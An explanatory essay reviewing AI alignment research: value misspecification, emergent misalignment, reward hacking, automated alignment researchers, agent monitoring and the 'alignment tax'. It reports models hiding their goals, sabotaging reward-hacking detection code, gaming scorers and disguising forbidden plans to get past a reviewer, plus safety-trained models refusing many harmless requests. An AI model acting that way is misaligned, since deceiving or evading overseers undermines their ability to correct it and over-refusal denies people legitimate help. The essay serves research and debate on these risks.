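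Deception also takes extra computation, because an AI that deceives its trainers has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Avoiding this is one of the few computational advantages a friendly AI would have, although the commenter who raised the point under Belrose and Pope's essay thought the advantage might be negligible.

Developers can sometimes correct a wrong goal like the one Salib described in the key-collecting AI. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to tell apart. Yudkowsky worries that with human values, the training examples may never include the situation that distinguishes the right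 goal from a similar but wrong one, and that nobody will notice the omission.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is too confident. They give good reasons to reject one argument for scheming, but that argument's conclusion could still be true, and their other reasons are short remarks about what neural networks tend to learn.

### Understanding values and acting on them

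Language models changed this debate because they understand ordinary human values rather well. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. Developers thus had something close to a usable description of human values that they could consult before anyone had built a superintelligence. Barnett thought that earlier writers on friendly AI had expected such a description to be much harder to get.

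Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. People had argued about this for years before language models. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, for instance, held that a machine that couldn't tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to be dangerous. The standard answer, which became the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care," is that a machine can understand a goal without having it. Sotala also gave this answer.

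The makers also cannot simply tell an AI to work out what friendliness is and adopt it later. They must put that instruction into the early system in a form it will follow, before there is a superintelligence that could explain how to do so.

The slogan is correct, but it addresses only part of Barnett's point. In the older picture, an early system was too limited to understand human values, and its goals were fixed by the time it could. Models now understand a great deal about human values while developers can still retrain them. Developers can therefore use one model to score another's behavior, where they once would have had to write the rules by hand. This makes the goal of training easier to specify but doesn't guarantee that training achieves it, because the scored model may learn to get high scores without sharing the scorer's values.

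Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that knowledge and values are inseparable in language models because the models absorb both from the same human text. He thinks the models have no drive toward survival or dominance and take their goals from their users' prompts. In his view, the real task is to make sure they apply the ethical values they have learned.

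He is probably right that training on human text gives models a much better start than a random draw of values would. But human text also describes liars, tyrants and murderers, often in detail. A model trained on it can produce many kinds of character, and which one it produces depends on later training.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare training to evolution, as Tegmark does. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it would have been hard to predict from this that people would enjoy sucralose, a sweetener that provides practically no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect a trained AI to want strange things that merely overlapped with good performance in training.

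*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes them for relying on comparisons with evolution instead of evidence, and for never offering a theory that data could refute. The criticism is fair insofar as the comparison does not show how often training would miss its target. Developers, unlike evolution, can also inspect their systems, talk to them and try again with better examples, at least while the systems are weaker than the developers.

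### Narrow training with broad effects

There is some evidence about how a model's values respond to training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, a well-behaved commercial model, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a small, specialized set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it.

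The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Some answers recommended that AIs enslave humanity. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached 50% for some models.

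When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment disappeared, even though the code was the same. Without that explanation, the model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its user. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. It then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

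A follow-up paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

In these results, teaching a model to write insecure code changed many of its values together, which suggests that they are not independent. This is awkward for both sides, because one careless set of examples can spoil behavior far outside its subject, but the same connection makes it easier to get everything right. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior in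 a model damaged this way. They also found a pattern of internal activity, resembling a villainous character, that largely controlled the misbehavior.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good influences also last. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about how AIs behave. Adding documents in which AIs behave well cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it. Later training weakened these differences but did not erase them, at least in small models and on a test that mostly measures what a model says it would do.

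### Learning to cheat

Developers sometimes accidentally reward commercial models for cheating, though they don't set out to train them on secretly insecure code. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this kind of cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, an AI that has to write a working program might make the test software exit early and report success.

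The researchers first gave a model documents describing such tricks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores worsened on tests of misalignment unrelated to coding tricks. In about half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to hide them. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, though they had not trained it to hide its goals or to sabotage code.

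After standard safety training, in which the model learned from human preferences about chat conversations, it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Yudkowsky predicted this sort of gap, where good conduct on one set of problems does not carry over to another.

A much simpler fix worked better. The researchers changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. Presumably, cheating with permission didn't imply that it was the kind of AI that breaks rules.

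The experiment shows that a bad value can arise from a flawed test, without malice, which is very close to the default case in the inevitability argument. But the researchers made cheating more likely than usual by supplying the tricks and selecting the tasks. The best fix was a change of wording, which a hurried project could use as easily as a careful one, provided somebody had already discovered and published it.

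### The preferences models already have

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' values directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. A utility function would not have fitted arbitrary answers well. The fit was better for larger and more capable models, which were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

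Some of the preferences were unpleasant. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Its developers surely chose neither preference. The researchers changed such preferences by training a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to questions not used in the training.

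However, the study forced models to choose, so a model with no real view about Japanese and American lives still had to give an answer, and a small, steady bias in those answers can look like a strange moral conviction. The exchange rates also come from a fitted curve, since nobody offered the model a trade of ten lives for one and observed what it did. These objections don't explain the consistency as easily. It suggests that more capable models have something more like a single set of preferences, so a wrong set would matter more.

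### Values under stronger optimization

How fragile a value system is depends partly on how strongly an AI optimizes for it. An AI that picks a sensible plan from a few ordinary ones can have somewhat wrong values and do little damage, but one that searches every possible arrangement of matter for the highest score will exploit whatever its makers forgot to specify. No present model can search like that, so experiments on present models cannot measure fragility under the level of optimization the argument assumes.

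If the claim is that any small difference in values ruins the future, it also implies that a future run entirely by your neighbor's values would be nearly worthless by yours, because people's values differ too. Most people do not believe this about their neighbors. But few people have had unlimited power, and those who came closest have often used it badly.

The models in these experiments also revealed their bad values readily. They recommended enslaving humanity in reply to idle questions, or wrote out their deceptive reasoning where researchers could read it, so the researchers could see whether a repair had worked. A superintelligence that understood the test and had something to lose by failing it might answer perfectly even if its values were bad. Its score would then not show whether a few hundred good examples had taught it better values or just better answers.

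This is less of a problem for competence. If an AI has a false belief about bridges, its bridges fall down, and it can learn from that even if no person understands the mistake. An AI with a false value gets no comparable feedback. The correction has to come from people, or from something that already shares their values, and it becomes unreliable once they can no longer judge what the AI is doing. Yudkowsky similarly says that finding the truth has a simple core, which carries over from easy problems to hard ones, and that morality has no such core.

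This is a better reason than counting to expect capable AI before friendly AI, but it does not make that order nearly certain, because a careless project today does not draw its AI's values at random. It trains the AI on human text because that is the cheapest source of intelligence, and it usually adds some training in good behavior because customers want a helpful product. Such a project could still produce an unfriendly superintelligence, but its AI would start with many more of the right values than the original argument assumed, and would have acquired most of them without the project trying to instill them.

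## Whether computing power helps capability research more than safety research

A careless project that trains its AI on human text needs a lot of computing power but relatively little theory. People who expect unfriendly AI to arrive first see two dangers in this, either of which could be real without the other. Cheap hardware may let people build AI they do not understand. Safety research may also gain less than capability research from extra workers and machines, because more of its steps must be done in sequence.

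### Cheap hardware and poorly understood AI

Hardware and software can partly replace each other. A Go program can reach a given strength with a clever method on a small computer or a crude method on a large one. Researchers therefore often speak of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a certain level of AI takes a team with ordinary algorithms 1,000 units of hardware, a team with algorithms ten times as efficient needs only 100. Once hardware costs a tenth as much, the ordinary team can reach that level for what the better team would have paid before.

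In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace summarized in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considered the effects of more hardware. It would bring AI sooner and reduce the understanding needed to build it. It would also enlarge the computing overhang, the stock of idle machines that Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe. The intelligence explosion would then be faster, and it would be harder to limit how much hardware the AI could reach. Small projects would have a better chance of winning, and Bostrom expected them to care less about safety.

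He also saw some benefits. A faster intelligence explosion makes it more likely that one agency will make decisions for the whole world, which he thought good in some respects. Cheap computers also led to the internet, which helped people study the risks of AI, but he suspected that existing hardware was already good enough for that. Kenzi Amodei, who discussed the chapter with Grace, objected that people in the 1960s probably also thought they had plenty of computing power. Her objection is a good reason to expect some unforeseen benefits from faster computers, though it isn't a reason to think badly understood AI is any safer.

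The history of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, mostly supports Bostrom's point about understanding. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave four reasons why neural networks had worked poorly for so long: the labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers started training from badly chosen numbers, and they used the wrong kind of simple function inside each artificial neuron. More data and faster machines solved the first two problems. The other two took ingenuity, but researchers could solve them by trying alternatives, without a theory of how a trained network thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares still describe AIs as "grown rather than crafted" in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, another page on their book's website.

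Yet the AI that developers grew in this way takes instructions in plain language. If they had bred a program by directed evolution, the method that worried Yudkowsky in 2001, they might have had no easy way to tell it what they wanted. The makers of a language model can ask it to be honest or to stop, check whether it does, and train it further if it doesn't, all without a theory of honesty. A model that complies may still have other goals, but large-scale training has replaced some of the understanding that seemed necessary for friendliness as well as for intelligence.

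Bostrom's worry about small projects has not come true at the frontier, because the leading developers spent more as hardware got cheaper. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city. A small group can afford to repeat what the leaders did some years ago, but that does not help it be first.

The overhang is harder to dismiss. Some people worried about AI used to argue for building it as quickly as possible, so that the smartest AI would always need most of the world's hardware and no single discovery could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of fast copies. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such an AI might discover far more efficient algorithms. They note that a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, so there should be plenty of room for improvement. An overhang can also appear when training ends. Suppose a company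 trains a model on 100,000 chips and needs ten chips to run one copy. Once training ends, it can run 10,000 copies on chips it already owns. That leaves people less time to correct a mistake, unless the copies can speed up safety research as well.

### Work that has to wait

Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher won't finish a project ten thousand times sooner if some steps have to wait for others. Computer engineers describe the limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the work is serial, and N workers divide the rest perfectly between them, then

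speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose capability research is 5% serial and safety research is 30% serial. These figures are invented, but they show how the law works:

| Workers | Speed-up of capability research (5% serial) | Speed-up of safety research (30% serial) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 3.3 | 6 |

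With 100 workers in each field instead of one, capability research goes about 17 times as fast and safety research about three times as fast. This is the effect Yudkowsky had in mind in 2013. But the advantage levels off. Going from 1,000 workers to a million hardly speeds up either field, because almost all the remaining time goes into steps that must be done one after another.

Safety research could finish first even if a larger share of it is serial. Suppose one researcher would need 100 years for the capability work and ten for the safety work. With 100 researchers on each, capability takes about six years and safety about three. If the safety work would take one researcher 40 years, the same team needs about twelve, and capability finishes first. The order depends on how many years the serial steps take in each field, which nobody has measured.

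Soares has offered a guess about safety research in a deliberately simple model. He supposes that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 are in five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 are in four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If general AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces, even if it completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

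He bases this on the history of mathematics and physics, where a generation often had to grow up with flawed concepts before somebody young enough to start afresh found better ones. He also thinks that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that talented newcomers tend to start a new line of work instead of advancing an existing one. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programs, for example, contribute little to each other.

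Those habits would be expected if the problem is serial, but also in a young field where nobody knows which approach is right. Twenty people pursuing twenty ideas in such a field are searching in parallel, and adding another twenty makes it more likely that somebody finds a good one. The model also leaves out the serial part of capability research, which a reader asked Soares about. The length of that part matters as much as the figure for safety, because if capability work had its own 25-year step, most of safety's disadvantage would disappear.

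### Two replies about economic growth

Grace replied to Yudkowsky's 2013 post on economic growth that he had the effect backwards. She argued that if the economy grows while the population stays the same, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done side by side, so the work becomes less parallel. Growth also gives researchers better tools and frees them from chores, which is rather like giving them more years before the deadline. She agreed that growth would still be harmful if it sped up AI but not people's ability to think and prepare, though she did not find it obvious that it did.

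Her reply is stronger when the researchers are AIs. Computing power can run more copies of an AI or run each copy faster, and Amdahl's law limits only the benefit of more copies. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person can do ten years of consecutive thinking in one year, so a field that consists entirely of such thinking gains as much as any other. Speed helps less when a step must wait for something outside the AI, such as a month-long training run or a person who must read the results. Anthropic called its bottleneck in code review a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

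Christiano objected more broadly that speeding up everything equally would change nothing, so the effect of growth depends on what it speeds up less. He argued that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, but speeds up wars and accidents less and natural disasters not at all. Fewer of these events would therefore happen before the world reached any given level of technology. He also expected better education and public discussion to make people more likely to notice a flaw in a research plan or to delay switching on a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky answered that growth would make people face the same decision sooner, with less time for thinking that has to be done in sequence.

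Christiano estimated that, even if he gave Yudkowsky's story some weight, a 1% rise in productivity would make the future only about 0.00002% worse. He considered that too small to outweigh almost any other effect of growth. This is a good answer to whether economic growth is bad, but it is less reassuring about computing power, which can grow quickly without improving schools or preventing wars. Whether cheap computing favors capability research depends much more on how well safety researchers can use it.

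### AI that does safety research

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether AI models that help build their successors could help alignment researchers just as much. It had AI agents research how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered a wider range of problems. The ten failures it studied included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), hallucination, reward hacking and obeying harmful requests that a user has disguised. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small model, and trained that model for about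 half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result. The agent then posted its findings to a forum shared with the other four and tried again.

The researchers did not allow an agent to copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions, and another AI read the agent's code to enforce this. They also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

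The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also improved the models on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. By Anthropic's account, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with an average of 20% for methods proposed by six experienced researchers.

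The researchers compared the agents with 28 people. Each person had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without trying them out and could not revise them. The agents made about 150 attempts per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. The unseen test makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole improvement,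 but the measured margin over the human researchers is probably too large. The comparison does show that fast trial and error can work better than a good first idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

The experiment also gives some evidence about whether safety work can be divided among many agents. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so a lack of human insight was apparently not what limited them on these problems. In the work on sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the gap with a shared forum and 17.1% without it. The agents therefore seemed to benefit from each other's work, although one run with the forum and one without is weak evidence.

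But they mostly refined known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own better answers, an idea already in the literature. The experiment did not require the new concepts that Soares expects will take decades to develop.

In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on a broad safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, but a weaker AI still made a stronger one safer by this measure. A friendly project would need that to happen repeatedly if AIs came to build their successors.

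Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating by agents in 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. The researchers caught much of the cheating because the agents wrote down what they were doing. They warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the scoring itself.

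### Problems without a score

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests for them already existed. With a test, an agent can try something, see the score and improve on it without waiting for a person. Much capability research has tests like this, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. A good deal of safety research now does too, whereas earlier friendliness research consisted of mathematics about hypothetical agents.

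No such test can show in advance whether a superintelligence will remain friendly, which is the most important safety question. Two nearer problems, supervising an AI whose work people can no longer judge and getting it to reveal what it knows, are also hard to score. Chen and colleagues cite a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers could be dangerous on such problems, because people might accept a mistaken result without noticing. Running more agents could produce more plausible answers, but someone would still have to find out which are true.

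Some failures have no test because they are new or extremely rare. Others may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. An agent making one attempt after another can finish 100 half-hour attempts in a little over two days, but 100 week-long attempts would take nearly two years. More hardware would allow many week-long attempts at once, but it could not shorten a sequence in which each attempt builds on the last.

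Some of this delay would also affect capability research, since a developer who wants an AI that works well for a week has to watch it work for a week. But long observation exposes poor work more reliably than it exposes hidden goals. On present evidence, computing power probably favors capability research, mainly because fewer safety problems can be scored reliably. People can narrow that gap by inventing better tests.

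### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working unsupervised). At level 3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* as doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

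If Claude instantly did the 26% of research work it leads and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people still supervise the tasks it leads.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. The company's evidence on this subject calls for some caution. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other faults. METR also thought the company had overlooked that AI could speed up research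 substantially before automating all of it. The new index at least measures partial automation, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its key figures.

The same disclosure shows how little human attention each agent gets. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One automatic monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. More computing power does not speed up human judgment, and Anthropic can add thousands of agents much faster than it can add people able to tell whether the agents' work is safe.

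### The share of computing that goes to safety

During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI was driving, the share was about 12%. This higher share is the opposite of what one would expect if safety work were especially hard to automate, though the figures cover only one company and one week.

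It is unclear how much of this was research. Raj and Mint both describe it as safety work, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that the computing went to safety monitoring. Monitoring 30,000 agents is worthwhile, but it would do little to solve the problem of stable goals. Anthropic warns that computing is an imperfect measure of a laboratory's commitment to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing as training a leading model.

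That warning is consistent with two explanations for the low share. Safety researchers may have many good uses for more computing but not get it, in which case the company can correct the imbalance whenever it likes. Or they may have few good uses for it, in which case Yudkowsky was right that computing power mainly helps capability research. The August study suggests a mixture of the two. Not counting what was needed to run the agents, 150 half-hour attempts on one failure take only about 75 hours on a single chip, so even a small safety team could run many more such experiments. But the agents could use those hours only because people had already spent much longer working out how to measure the failure.

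## What alignment costs in computing and performance

The alignment tax is the extra computing, extra time or lost performance that comes with aligning an AI, and that a developer could avoid by skipping safety work. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Yudkowsky and credits Christiano, whose research programme aims to keep the tax low, with popularizing the term. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes as no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned AI, and a maximum tax, where aligning an AI destroys all its performance.

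### Four costs and how to measure them

Measuring the alignment tax properly requires two systems that differ only in the safety work. Suppose developers copy a partly trained model and give both copies the same further training in mathematics, coding and following instructions. They then add safety training to one copy. The other copy shows the system the developers would have had without it.

| Cost | What it includes | Comparison with the unaligned twin |
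|---|---|---|
| Training computing | Safety training and the experiments needed to design it | Extra computing, as a share of the twin's total |
| Running cost | Monitors, longer reasoning, repeated attempts | Extra computing per task for work of the same quality |
| Lost capability | Lower scores and refusals of harmless requests | Difference in results on the same tasks |
| Delay | Collecting examples, testing and fixing faults | Extra time before release |

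In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's early alignment work, expresses lost capability as the extra computing needed to run a model. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but that counts the first answer as an extra.) This conversion doesn't work if the aligned model can no longer solve a problem however often it tries. Keeping a model's written reasoning readable can also take extra computing, if the model could have reached the same answer through shorter steps that people cannot follow.

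The time alignment takes may matter more than the computing it uses. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* considers schemes that take the best available AIs and train them to have human values. It rates these schemes as fairly competitive on cost and very competitive on performance, but predicts that they will take longer to get working than other alignment proposals. This assessment is only an impression, but it fits the argument that safety research has more steps that must be done in sequence.

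### When alignment training paid for itself

OpenAI published some of the first detailed figures on aligning a large model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers began with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had learned only to continue text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked models' answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples and trained a second model to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 write answers that the second model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

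Pretraining GPT-3, the first stage, in which it learned to predict text, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the computing used for pretraining.

Computing was only part of the expense. Leike guesses that all the development work on InstructGPT, including researchers and contractors, cost roughly 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and later took about three, because the team could reuse its data and code.

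InstructGPT also lost some capability, scoring lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the tests but remained behind on translation and two reading tests.

On requests from OpenAI's customers, the improvement was much larger than these losses. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

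When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three ideas for other stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A model that does what people ask is much easier to sell, so the training that made models better behaved also sped up their adoption. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses the term "alignment windfall" for safety work that also benefits a company in the short run.

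A company that skipped this training would have had a worse product, so the windfall did not favor careless developers. But the sales also helped pay for more capable models, which leaves less time to solve harder safety problems.

These figures don't quite measure an alignment tax, because raw GPT-3 is the wrong baseline. A company that cared nothing about safety would still have trained its model to follow instructions. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions, producing much more toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers explicitly asked for it. The 1.8% of extra computing therefore went mostly toward making the model follow instructions, which careful and careless developers would both do.

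*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring how safety training affects performance. Contractors at Anthropic picked the more helpful of two answers in ordinary conversations. In other conversations, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful one so that the researchers could train against it. After this training, small models did worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no worked examples, and equally well when given a few. The training also made models that already specialized in code better at programming.

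Bai and colleagues warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. They also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because a model can avoid harm by giving useless answers. Anthropic's earlier study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had likewise found that modest alignment measures did not reduce the performance of large models.

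*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a similar reversal with size, but in the relationship between truthfulness and reasoning. As models within a family get larger, truthfulness falls while reasoning improves until they reach a critical size, after which both improve together. The critical size depends on how developers train the model. This is encouraging about truthfulness, but the paper does not measure how adding safety training to a particular model affects its performance or how much computing it requires.

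Customers don't reward every kind of safety. They notice an unhelpful answer immediately, but have no way to notice that a model has acquired a dangerous long-term goal. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. The rivals became more widely used, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. He thinks even a 10% loss of performance from alignment might make a model uncompetitive in a market where customers can switch easily.

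### The safety tax on reasoning models

The encouraging results from 2022 came from models that mostly answered straight away. Reasoning models, which developers began selling in late 2024, write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety training would damage their reasoning ability.

Researchers trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. They compared two sets of responses, one with a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a flat refusal and one with long reasoning. Training required very little computing, taking about ten minutes with the short responses and fifteen with the long ones on eight high-end chips. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with the short responses and to 30.8% with the long ones.

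But ten minutes of training on the short refusals nearly halved the model's average score on mathematics and science, from 63.4% to 32.5%. That was below the 40.8% it had scored before its reasoning training. Training on long responses lowered scores less. On another model, it reduced the score on a hard science test by only about one point, but harmful answers also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

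One explanation is that the model was learning to imitate reasoning unlike its own. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model restate the safety examples in its own words before they trained it on them. The model kept much more of its reasoning ability than it did with the original examples, but its average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. As few as ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognize many harmful requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety reasoning from the start and also reports a better balance between safety and reasoning.

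Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further and tried to eliminate the loss. They define the safety tax as

T = max(0, J<sub>before</sub> − J<sub>after</sub>)

where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks. Their method trains on safety examples and reasoning problems together. At each step it calculates one adjustment that would improve safety, g<sub>s</sub>, and another that would improve reasoning, g<sub>r</sub>. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that opposes reasoning:

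g′<sub>s</sub> = g<sub>s</sub> − [min(0, g<sub>s</sub> · g<sub>r</sub>) / |g<sub>r</sub>|²] g<sub>r</sub>

The corrected adjustment cannot make reasoning worse when steps are very small, but the steps used in practice are larger, so small losses can build up. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while general ability hardly changed.

| Model and safety training | Average ability before | Average ability after |
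|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion, short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion, long reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion, short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion, refusals in its own words | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 |

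The three groups used different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Sun and colleagues also applied their method to a model with 671 billion parameters, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Their results don't quite show that the tax has disappeared. Their models received extra training in reasoning as well as safety, so the right comparison is with a model that received only the reasoning training, which might have scored higher than the original model. Their formula also leaves out refusals of harmless requests. On tests made up of such requests, many of which look dangerous at first sight, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7%, and the safety-trained version refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, with slightly lower safety scores. Judging by its safety scores, the model in the table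 is the one that refused 47.7%.

A 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that earlier remedies also left a slight loss of performance. Developers can try to avoid this loss by starting alignment during a model's first training. *Alignment Pretraining*, the experiment that added stories of well-behaved AIs to that training, found only a marginal effect on general ability and needed no new algorithm.

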